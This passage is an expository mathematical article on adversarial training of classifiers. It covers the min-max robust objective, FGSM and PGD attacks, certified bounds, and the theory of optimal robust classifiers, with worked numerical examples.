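# The objective of adversarial training and the role of its inner maximisation

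## What is adversarial training asked to minimise?

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the label the classifier assigns. Instead of fitting the model to the original examples, as ordinary training does, it first replaces each example with the version that gives the highest loss among those a fixed rule permits. The quantity to minimise therefore contains a maximisation for every example, which the trainer has to solve or approximate again each time the model's parameters change.

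### From average loss to worst-case loss

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns one score per class. Its predicted label $\hat y_\theta(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The zero-one loss is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The classifier's error is the expected zero-one loss over the distribution $D$ that produces inputs $x$ and true labels $y$:

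$$\mathrm{err}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_\theta(x)\neq y\}.$$

The distribution $D$ is unknown, so training uses the average loss over a finite sample. Gradient methods cannot usefully minimise the zero-one loss, because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually leaves every predicted label the same. Practitioners therefore minimise a continuous surrogate loss $\ell$, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. When the model is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has probability at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is therefore never below the zero-one loss. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) stresses how much ordinary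 training depends on this inequality, since reducing the surrogate lowers an upper bound on the error.

A model with a low average error can still fail on inputs very close to the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the model's loss, the error rose to 99%. Inputs that a model misclassifies even though they are close to correctly classified ones are called adversarial examples. They arise partly because small changes add up across coordinates. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, changing every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no coordinate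 changes by more than $\epsilon$.

### The perturbation set

A "small change" to an input $x$ is defined by a perturbation set $U(x)$, which contains every input an adversary may change $x$ into. Three kinds of perturbation set are common. An $\ell_\infty$ set contains every point whose coordinates each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. An $\ell_2$ set contains every point within straight-line distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. An $\ell_0$ set, or $\ell_0$ neighbourhood, contains every point that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ coordinates, by any amount the input format allows.

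Take a picture of three pixels, $x=(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.9)$, with brightnesses between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon=0.1$ and $k=1$.

| Changed input | In the $\ell_\infty$ set? | In the $\ell_2$ set? | In the $\ell_0$ set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.25, 0.45, 0.95) | yes | yes | no |
| (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) | yes | no | no |
| (1.0, 0.5, 0.9) | no | no | yes |

The $\ell_\infty$ set is a box around $x$, and the $\ell_2$ set is a ball inside that box. The $\ell_0$ set is three line segments, each running from one end of the brightness range to the other.

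The choice of the set $U(x)$ is a modelling decision that the rest of the theory takes as given. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) aims for a $U(x)$ that captures perceptual similarity and uses the $\ell_\infty$ box as a first approximation. The tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness* (Mądry and Kolter) list rotations and translations among the alternatives and call the choice an important question, but leave it aside.

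With $U(x)$ fixed, the robust error is the expected worst-case zero-one loss:

$$R_{01}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{x'\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_\theta(x')\neq y\}.$$

The maximum is 1 as soon as a single point of $U(x)$ gets the wrong label, so $R_{01}$ is the probability that such a point exists. Putting the surrogate in place of the zero-one loss gives the robust surrogate risk, and minimising it is the min-max problem that most papers mean by adversarial training:

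$$\min_\theta R_\ell(\theta),\qquad R_\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y),$$

where $f_\theta(x')$ stands for the scores at $x'$. The search for $x'$ with $\theta$ fixed is the inner maximisation, and the choice of $\theta$ is the outer minimisation. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) puts the aim in terms of its solution: an optimal classifier should be close to the right label on the entire ball around each training point.

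The three-pixel picture shows that the worst-case loss depends on the perturbation set. Suppose there are two classes, the true class is "positive", and the model predicts "positive" whenever the score $s(x)=x_1-2x_2+x_3+0.2$ is above zero. At the original input $s=0.3$, so the prediction is correct. The worst point of the $\ell_\infty$ box is $(0.1,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, where $s=-0.1$ and the prediction is wrong. Within the $\ell_2$ ball the score falls no lower than about 0.055, so the prediction stays correct. In the $\ell_0$ neighbourhood the adversary can set the middle pixel to 1, which lowers the score to $-0.7$ and makes the prediction wrong. For the same model and input, the worst-case zero-one loss is therefore 1 for the $\ell_\infty$ box, 0 for the $\ell_2$ ball and 1 for the $\ell_0$ neighbourhood.

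Both formulas compare the prediction at $x'$ with the label of $x$, so they assume that the true label is constant on $U(x)$. This cannot be checked against the training data, because the points between training examples are unlabelled. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as using a heuristic labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give this as the reason to keep $\epsilon$ small, because in a small enough neighbourhood one can look for bad inputs without already knowing the map from inputs to labels that is being learned. If $U(x)$ is too large, the objective becomes meaningless. Mądry and colleagues point to the accuracy of 70% at $\epsilon=0.7$ in *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015). An adversary who may move each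 pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the digit, so the 70% shows only that the attack used in the evaluation was weak.

### Who moves second

Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the trainer chooses $\theta$ first and the adversary responds knowing $\theta$, the input and its label. Robey and colleagues make this order explicit by writing the problem in two levels, in which the defender minimises the error at $x'$ subject to the constraint that $x'$ is a best response to the defender's $\theta$. If the adversary had to choose first, the trainer could do at least as well, since a minimum of maxima is never smaller than the corresponding maximum of minima.

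Security researchers call an attacker with access to the model "white-box". A "black-box" attacker lacks that access and may have to build adversarial examples on another network and hope that they also fool the target. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it against both kinds of attack using the same seven-step procedure. It kept 50.0% accuracy when the attack used the network's own gradients and 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy. Under the min-max objective, the network must resist the stronger, white-box attacker. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, argue for the same standard on the ground that defences relying on the attacker's ignorance could turn out to give no robustness.

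The adversary also gets to treat every example separately. For a sample of $n$ examples, the total worst-case loss is a sum of $n$ maxima, and it equals one joint maximum over all perturbations together:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i'\in U(x_i)}\ell(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i)\;=\;\max_{x_1'\in U(x_1),\dots,x_n'\in U(x_n)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i).$$

Maximising each example's loss separately gives the same total as maximising the sum jointly, because $x_i'$ appears only in the $i$-th term and the choice of one perturbation doesn't restrict the others. Say the adversary has two moves, $a$ and $b$, which give losses of 0.9 and 0.2 on one image and 0.4 and 0.5 on another. Separate maximisation yields $0.9+0.5=1.4$, and so does a search over all four pairs of moves. The equality can fail when the choices are linked. An adversary who must apply the same move to both images gets at most $0.9+0.4=1.3$.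 *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the equality to write adversarial training as a standard min-max problem with a separable inner part. Separability also lets a trainer attack a whole batch of images in parallel.

### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between the two players.

1. Draw a small batch of training examples $(x_i,y_i)$.
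2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and run an attack on each example, which returns a point $x_i'$ of $U(x_i)$ with a high loss.
3. Compute the average surrogate loss at the pairs $(x_i',y_i)$ and its gradient with respect to $\theta$, treating the $x_i'$ as constants.
4. Take one descent step in $\theta$ and go back to the first step. The next time an example comes up it needs a fresh attack, because the old perturbation was aimed at a model that has since changed.

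Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the descent step lowers the worst-case loss.

The attack in the loop is usually one of two. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, replaces the loss near $x$ by its linear approximation. A linear function on an $\ell_\infty$ box reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of the gradient say which corner:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

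For an $\ell_2$ ball, the same reasoning gives a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient itself. The method is exact when the linear approximation ranks the points in the ball correctly by loss, as in two-class logistic regression. On a deep network, it can find a point whose loss is far below the maximum, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than optimality.

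Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point. The name is a little confusing, since the steps go up the loss. After every step it projects back into the permitted set:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the nearest point of $U(x)$. For an $\ell_\infty$ box, it clips each coordinate to its allowed interval. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gives this formula. On the three-pixel picture with $\alpha=0.04$, the first step lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.14 and the second lowers it to $-0.02$. The third step would leave the box, but clipping keeps it inside, and the score reaches its true worst value of $-0.1$. FGSM reaches this value in a single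 step because the model is linear.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point in the box. For MNIST they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\epsilon=0.3$. For CIFAR-10, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, they used seven steps of size 2 with $\epsilon=8$. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Shaham and colleagues estimated that a one-step attack doubles training time. By the same count, seven steps multiply it by about eight.

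### History of the formulation

The mathematics of adversarial training is older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. The field of robust optimisation later developed from this idea. It deals with problems whose data are known only to lie in some "uncertainty set", and looks for the solution with the best worst case over that set. By 2009 Xu and colleagues had applied robust optimisation to linear classifiers with perturbed inputs. The earliest work that Mądry and Kolter list on inputs crafted to deceive a classifier dates from 2004.

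Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. They also tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, but generating each adversarial input required a slow constrained optimisation. A year later, FGSM made these inputs much faster to generate. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss at $x$ and the loss at its FGSM perturbation, and the error of their MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They noted that the procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error, or as learning to play a game against an adversary.

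In November 2015, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* and a paper by Shaham and colleagues turned the remark into an explicit min-max problem. Shaham and colleagues also dropped the clean half of the mixture and updated $\theta$ only on perturbed examples. Both groups linearised the inner problem because they thought a full solution was out of reach. Mądry and colleagues introduced the version that became standard in 2017. They contributed less through the formula than by arguing for a more thorough solution of the inner maximisation. They ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starting points around a single image, found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, and concluded that several gradient steps solve the problem well enough to train on.

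### Three substitutions

The robust error is what one would like to minimise. What the loop lowers differs from it in three places.

Adversarial training replaces the zero-one loss with a surrogate, cross-entropy, which the trainer minimises and the attack maximises. Minimising a surrogate is standard in ordinary learning, but Robey and colleagues object to the adversary maximising one, because maximising an upper bound on the error need not produce an error.

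Adversarial training uses an attack in place of the exact maximum. Wong and Kolter note that exact solvers, which search combinatorially through the network's internal states, seem prohibitively hard to scale even to medium-sized networks. Attacks need much less computation, but they don't guarantee that they have found the maximum. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used evaluation package, well past their default limits. The number of steps needed to reach the best value varied from image to image, and the default limits usually stopped the attacks too early to reach it.

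Adversarial training uses a sample in place of the distribution, as all machine learning does, but testing on held-out data is a weaker check here. In ordinary learning, the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. Uesato and colleagues point out that the held-out loss under an attack is a downward-biased estimate of the expected worst-case loss, because the attack can miss the worst point and can never find a higher loss. More test data does not reduce this bias.

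### Lower bound, true maximum, upper bound

The last observation is half of an ordering that holds for every model and every input:

$$\underbrace{\ell(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{att}}),y)}_{\text{loss found by an attack}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)}_{\text{true maximum}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\overline{\ell}_\theta(x,y)}_{\text{relaxed upper bound}}.$$

The left inequality holds because $x_{\mathrm{att}}$ is itself a point of $U(x)$. The right one comes from relaxation, which replaces the set of outcomes the adversary can reach with a larger set that is easier to search. Wong and Kolter take the irregular set of score vectors that a network can produce on $U(x)$ and enclose it in a convex set. If no point of the convex set changes the predicted class, no permitted input can change it either. In this way they guaranteed a test error below 5.8% for an MNIST network against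 every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size 0.1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sort training methods by the same ordering, with adversarial training on the lower-bound side and "certified training", which minimises a relaxed bound, on the upper-bound side.

We can compute all three numbers for the three-pixel model. With two classes the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and its true maximum over the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.1 is 0.666. An attack that stops halfway to the edge of the ball finds 0.608. Relaxing the ball to the box that encloses it gives 0.744, which is a valid upper bound but a pessimistic one, because the box contains a misclassified point and the ball does not.

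Uesato and colleagues measured how wide the left-hand gap can be by attacking published defences again with stronger methods. Accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% for a denoising defence for the photograph collection ImageNet. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its original 47%. This is good evidence for adversarial training, but a failed attack doesn't show that untried attacks would also fail. Weaker attacks overstate robustness, as the same network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

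*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) warns that minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss rewards parameters for which the bound is loose, so the optimiser may drift towards models that are hard to attack but not robust. Minimising an upper bound is safer because it penalises looseness.

The exact worst-case surrogate loss, divided by $\log 2$, is an upper bound on the worst-case zero-one loss. An attack that misses the exact maximum finds a smaller loss, which may be too small to give an upper bound. In the $\ell_\infty$ example, PGD stopped after one step gives a cross-entropy of 0.626, or 0.90 after division by $\log 2$, while the worst-case zero-one loss is 1. The exact maximum is 0.744, or 1.07 after division, which is above the zero-one loss as expected.

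## What is the best possible classifier under worst-case zero-one loss?

Suppose the trainer makes none of the three substitutions. The trainer knows the distribution $D$, minimises the zero-one loss itself, and faces an exact adversary, which finds a misclassified point of $U(x)$ whenever there is one. The trainer may also use any classifier, whether or not a network can represent it. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one that reaches the lowest robust error under these conditions. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) compares a robust accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10, for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of over 99%. Better training can narrow such a gap, but it cannot reduce the robust error below that of an adversarial Bayes classifier.

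Most of the theory deals with two classes and takes $U(x)$ to be the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ in some norm. A classifier is then a set $A$, the inputs it labels positive, and its complement $A^c$ gets the negative label. Let $P_+(S)$ be the probability that an example is positive and lies in the set $S$, and define $P_-(S)$ in the same way for negative examples. Let $S^\epsilon$, the expansion of $S$, be the set of inputs from which a move of length at most $\epsilon$ can reach $S$. The adversary defeats the classifier on a positive example exactly when the example lies in $(A^c)^\epsilon$, so

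$$R_{01}(A)=P_+\big((A^c)^\epsilon\big)+P_-\big(A^\epsilon\big).$$

### Two normal distributions

Suppose two equally likely classes on the real line are normally distributed with variance 1, the positive class with mean $+1$ and the negative class with mean $-1$. The sign classifier labels $x$ positive when $x>0$. It misclassifies a positive-class input with probability $\Phi(-1)=0.159$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. By symmetry, it errs equally often on the negative class, so its overall error is 0.159. If an adversary can shift any input by up to $\epsilon=0.5$, the classifier misclassifies every positive-class input with $x\le 0.5$. This happens with probability $\Phi(-0.5)=0.309$, which by symmetry is also the robust error.

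The difference of 0.150 is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within 0.5 of the decision boundary. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) splits every classifier's robust error this way, into the ordinary error and a kind of perimeter of the set $A$, weighted by how much data lies near it.

No classifier can have a robust error below 0.309. Suppose an adversary ignores the classifier, subtracting 0.5 from every positive input and adding 0.5 to every negative one, which the rules permit. The classes are now normal around $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the lowest ordinary error any classifier can achieve on them is $\Phi(-0.5)=0.309$. An adversary who takes the classifier into account can do at least as much damage. The sign classifier achieves 0.309, so it is an adversarial Bayes classifier.

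At $\epsilon=1$ the same kind of shift gives both classes the same normal distribution, centred at 0. The input then carries no information about the label, and every classifier errs half the time. A stronger adversary can still make this shift, so the best robust error is at least one half for every $\epsilon\ge 1$. A constant classifier achieves this bound because no perturbation changes its prediction.

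| $\epsilon$ | Robust error of the sign classifier | Robust error of a constant classifier | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.309 |
| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Frank proves more generally that, for two equally likely normal classes with the same variance, the midpoint threshold is optimal exactly when $\epsilon$ is at most half the distance between the means, and the constant classifiers are optimal exactly when $\epsilon$ is at least half that distance.

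Up to $\epsilon=1$, robustness costs nothing in this example, since the sign classifier also has the lowest ordinary error. That is a consequence of the symmetry. Let both classes have mean 0 instead, with standard deviation 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class. The best classifier labels an interval $(-b,b)$ positive. Frank shows that, with $p_+$ and $p_-$ the densities of $P_+$ and $P_-$, its upper edge must satisfy

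$$p_+(b-\epsilon)=p_-(b+\epsilon).$$

Moving the edge outwards slightly means that positive inputs near $b-\epsilon$ are now classified correctly under attack, but negative inputs near $b+\epsilon$ no longer are. At the optimum, these two effects on the robust error cancel. This condition gives $b=1.36$ without an adversary and $b=2.35$ at $\epsilon=0.5$, so the optimal edge moves almost twice as far as the adversary can move an input. The classifier with $b=1.36$ has an ordinary error of 0.339 but a robust error of 0.519, which is worse than predicting the same class for every input. Using $b=2.35$ lowers the robust error to 0.455 but raises the ordinary error to 0.389.

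### Why existence needs a proof

In ordinary classification, the best classifier chooses the label with the higher conditional probability at each $x$. The choice at $x$ affects only the error at $x$, so making the best choice at each point minimises the total error. Under an adversary, the label at a point affects the error on every example that the adversary can move there, so the best label can't be chosen separately at each point. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) start from this difficulty in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. Without a formula for the minimiser, one may not exist, because the robust errors of a sequence of classifiers could approach an infimum that no classifier attains, much as $1/x^2$ approaches zero as $x$ grows.

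Awasthi and colleagues take a sequence of sets $A_n$ whose robust errors approach the infimum, pick a subsequence that converges, and show that the limit has a robust error no higher than the infimum. Convergence is hard to guarantee because sets can keep changing in ever finer detail. Alternating stripes of width $1/n$, for example, do not converge as $n$ grows. Expansion removes this detail, because once the stripes are narrower than $\epsilon$, their expansion is the whole line. They show that for any sequence of sets, some subsequence has expansions that converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume. They therefore assume that at least one class has a density, so that a set of zero volume also has zero probability for that class. The conference version of their theorem lacked this assumption, and the extended version corrects the omission.

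A more basic problem is that the robust error may not be well defined, because the formula for $R_{01}(A)$ presupposes that $A^\epsilon$ has a probability. Probability theory starts from the Borel sets, which one can build from boxes by countably many unions, intersections and complements. An expansion is a union of uncountably many balls, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that a Borel set can have an expansion that is not Borel. For such a classifier, the probability that some point of $U(x)$ is misclassified is undefined until one extends the probability distribution to more sets. This is possible because the expansion of a Borel set is always "universally measurable", meaning that every probability distribution extends to it in exactly one way. Awasthi and colleagues work with all universally measurable sets from the start, since expanding one of them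 always gives another. The problem never arises for a network with continuous scores, because the inputs with positive scores form an open set, the others form a closed set, and both have Borel expansions.

The definition also needs a rule for ties, and Awasthi and colleagues label a score of exactly zero as negative. The rule matters when single inputs carry positive probability. For example, suppose half the probability is on a positive example at 0.5 and half on a negative example at $-0.5$, with $\epsilon=0.5$ and $x$ itself as the score. The adversary can move either example to 0 but not past it. If zero counts as negative, only the positive example can be misclassified, and the robust error is one half. If zero counted as an error for both classes, the robust error would be 1. Frank notes that when the classes have densities and the classifier is a union of intervals, including or excluding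 the endpoints doesn't change the robust error. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) constructs best classifiers by comparing a suitable function of the input with one half, and finds that they are optimal whichever label ties receive.

### The adversary as a mover of probability

In the normal example, we identified the best possible classifier by finding a fixed attack that no classifier could beat. Such an attack exists for every pair of classes if we describe the adversary as changing distributions instead of single inputs.

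A distribution $Q'$ lies in the $\infty$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $Q$ if one can turn $Q$ into $Q'$ by moving every bit of probability a distance of at most $\epsilon$. In symbols, the distance between the two is

$$W_\infty(Q,Q')=\inf_{\gamma}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\;\|x-x'\|.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution of pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ follows $Q$ and $x'$ follows $Q'$. The essential supremum is the longest move in the plan, ignoring moves of total probability zero. The more familiar Wasserstein distances average over the moves instead. Moving 1% of the probability a distance of 10 gives an average of 0.1, but the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance can be as large as 10. The longest move is the right measure here because $U(x)$ limits the adversary at each input separately.

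Pydi and Jog prove that the largest probability any distribution in this ball gives to a set $S$ is exactly $Q(S^\epsilon)$. The adversary therefore gains or loses nothing by choosing a whole distribution at once, and the robust error becomes a maximum over two balls:

$$R_{01}(A)=\max_{Q_+,\,Q_-}\big\{Q_+(A^c)+Q_-(A)\big\},\qquad W_\infty(P_+,Q_+)\le\epsilon,\quad W_\infty(P_-,Q_-)\le\epsilon.$$

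Their minimax theorem states that the order of the two choices doesn't matter:

$$\min_A\;\max_{Q_+,\,Q_-}\big\{Q_+(A^c)+Q_-(A)\big\}\;=\;\max_{Q_+,\,Q_-}\;\min_A\big\{Q_+(A^c)+Q_-(A)\big\}.$$

On the right-hand side, the adversary first chooses two distributions, and the trainer then chooses the best ordinary classifier for them. The two sides are equal, so neither player gains by moving second.

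Pydi and Jog prove it using the fact that expansion has a kind of diminishing returns. If $v(S)=P(S^\epsilon)$, then $v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)\le v(S)+v(T)$, and Huber and Strassen derived minimax tests for set functions with this property in 1973. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, remove the assumption of densities, which they say the earlier theorem needs. For two classes and norm balls, their version holds for all finite Borel measures on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and guarantees that an optimal attack exists, as does an optimal classifier that is a Borel set.

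Pydi and Jog give the optimal value a form that needs no classifier. For equally likely classes,

$$\min_A R_{01}(A)=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\epsilon\big),$$

where $D_\epsilon$ comes from pairing positive inputs with negative ones. It is the smallest achievable share of pairs whose members lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart. If two inputs lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other, the adversary can send both to their midpoint, where any classifier is wrong about one of them. In the normal example with $\epsilon=0.5$, one can pair at most 61.7% of the positive inputs with negative inputs no more than 1 away. That leaves $D_\epsilon=0.383$ and a best robust error of 0.309. The best robust error is zero only if the two classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart.

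With finitely many possible inputs, the same idea works for any perturbation sets, including $\ell_0$ neighbourhoods. Call a positive and a negative example a conflict if their perturbation sets overlap. A classifier can be robustly right on a collection of examples exactly when the collection contains no conflict, so the trainer has to give up at least one example from each conflict. By a standard result of graph theory, the smallest total probability the trainer can give up equals the largest probability the adversary can match up in conflicting pairs. Take four equally likely examples on a line with $\epsilon=1$, positive at 0 and 3 and negative at 1.5 and 8. The negative example at 1.5 conflicts with both positive ones, but the adversary can match it only once, so the best robust error is one quarter. The classifier "positive up to 4.5" achieves this by giving up the example at 1.5.

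For spaces other than $\mathbb{R}^d$, Pydi and Jog's general proof requires every two points to have a midpoint, which is not true in some discrete spaces. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a best possible classifier exists when the adversary makes a simple form of character substitution in text, but leave open whether one exists when the adversary rotates the input.

An optimal attack and an optimal classifier form an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If there are several adversarial Bayes classifiers, the attack is a best response to each of them. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove the corresponding statement for surrogate losses and suggest that it may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on another. If so, the examples are a property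 of the data more than of any one model. But this explanation assumes that networks are close to optimal, and trained networks may be far from it. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues were clearly weaker when made on an independently trained copy than when made on the network itself.

### Restricted model classes and randomised classifiers

The minimax theorem assumes that the trainer can use any measurable classifier. With a smaller class, the adversary can gain a lot by moving second. Suppose that all examples are positive and sit at 0, that $\epsilon=1$, and that the trainer must choose between two classifiers: $h_1$ predicts "positive" below 0.5, and $h_2$ predicts "positive" above $-0.5$. An adversary who moves second can defeat $h_1$ by moving the input to 1 and $h_2$ by moving it to $-1$, so both classifiers have a robust error of 1. An adversary who must commit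 first does best by moving half the examples to 1 and half to $-1$, which gives either classifier an error of 1/2. The minimax error of 1 is therefore larger than the maximin error of 1/2.

A randomised classifier closes this gap. If the trainer uses $h_1$ or $h_2$ with probability one half each, and the adversary knows these probabilities but not which classifier the draw will select, the worst-case expected error is one half, because only $h_1$ errs at 1 and only $h_2$ errs at $-1$. Pydi and Jog cite a result of Meunier and colleagues that gives an equilibrium in randomised strategies for parametrised classifiers in general. The benefit disappears if the adversary sees the outcome of the draw before moving, because the expected loss is then an average of the robust errors of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which cannot be less than the lower of the two.

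If the trainer can choose any classifier, randomising doesn't help with two classes, because some deterministic classifier is already optimal. With three classes it can help. Suppose three equally likely examples, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9, and the adversary can move a point by up to 1. Each pair of perturbation sets overlaps, but no point lies in all three. To be robustly right about an example, a deterministic classifier must give its whole perturbation set the correct label. Because the sets overlap, it can do this for at most one example, so its robust error is at least $2/3$. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two sets overlap, and name the only possible class elsewhere. It is then right with probability at least one half at every point the adversary can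 reach, and its robust error is one half.

### Limit theorems for the empirical optimum

The discussion so far assumes that the trainer knows $D$. With only $n$ examples, the trainer can solve the same ideal problem on the sample, but its optimal value varies from sample to sample. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Kim and Kwon proved two central limit theorems for this value, for any fixed number of classes and for randomised classifiers.

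Their theorems do not cover the usual adversary with a hard limit $\epsilon$, and one of their examples shows why. Three equally likely classes sit at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and $\epsilon=1$. The three perturbation sets share only the origin. The adversary sends every example there, so the best classifier can only guess, and the optimal robust error is $2/3$. If the third class moves left by $1/n$, its perturbation set no longer meets the other two. The adversary can then confuse only the first two classes, and the optimal robust error drops to $1/3$ however small the shift is.

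Kim and Kwon therefore replace the hard limit with a penalty, such as $(\|x-x'\|/\epsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. The adversary may move an input any distance, and tries to maximise the expected error minus the expected penalty. As $p$ grows, the penalty approaches zero for moves shorter than $\epsilon$ and infinity for longer ones. At small $p$, this soft adversary differs noticeably from the hard one. With $p=2$, for example, moving two inputs at distance $r$ to their midpoint adds one error and incurs a total penalty of $r^2/(2\epsilon^2)$. The soft adversary benefits from this only when $r<1.41\epsilon$, whereas the hard adversary can do it up to $2\epsilon$.

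Let $V_n$ be the optimal value on a sample of $n$ independent examples. The first theorem states that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb{E}[V_n]\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\quad\text{in distribution}.$$

The result requires a cost that is continuous, symmetric, strictly convex and eventually steeper than any linear function, and that meets a technical condition on its shape. It also requires the dual of the adversary's transport problem to have a unique solution $g$. One can read $g(x,y)$ as the minimum, over all moves from $x$, of the probability of a correct prediction plus the cost of the move. The limiting variance $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $g(x,y)$ for a random example. To this order, $V_n$ therefore fluctuates as if the trainer had known the optimal classifier in advance and only averaged its loss over the sample.

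The theorem is centred at $\mathbb{E}[V_n]$, the average over samples of size $n$, which may differ from the optimal value $V$ for the true distribution, so it doesn't yield a confidence interval for $V$. The second theorem removes this bias but changes the problem. It adds smooth random noise to the inputs in both the sample and the population, then compares the two optimal values after smoothing. It also needs the data to have light enough tails, as bounded data do. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that $g$ is unique, instead of assuming it, when both classes have densities with connected supports and the optimal attack leaves some probability unmatched.

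For the soft cost, the same paper bounds how much worse the classifier fitted to the sample performs than the best one. In $d\ge 3$ dimensions, the expected excess is at most of order $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Halving that bound takes $2^d$ times as much data. This is about a thousand times as much in ten dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. For bounded data, Kim and Kwon replace $d$ with a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller.

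## When can the worst perturbation be found exactly?

For a linear classifier with two classes, a short formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, so the adversary does not have to search. Let the labels be $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and suppose the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. The margin $m=y(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The usual surrogate losses are decreasing functions $\phi(m)$, and for cross-entropy $\phi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$.

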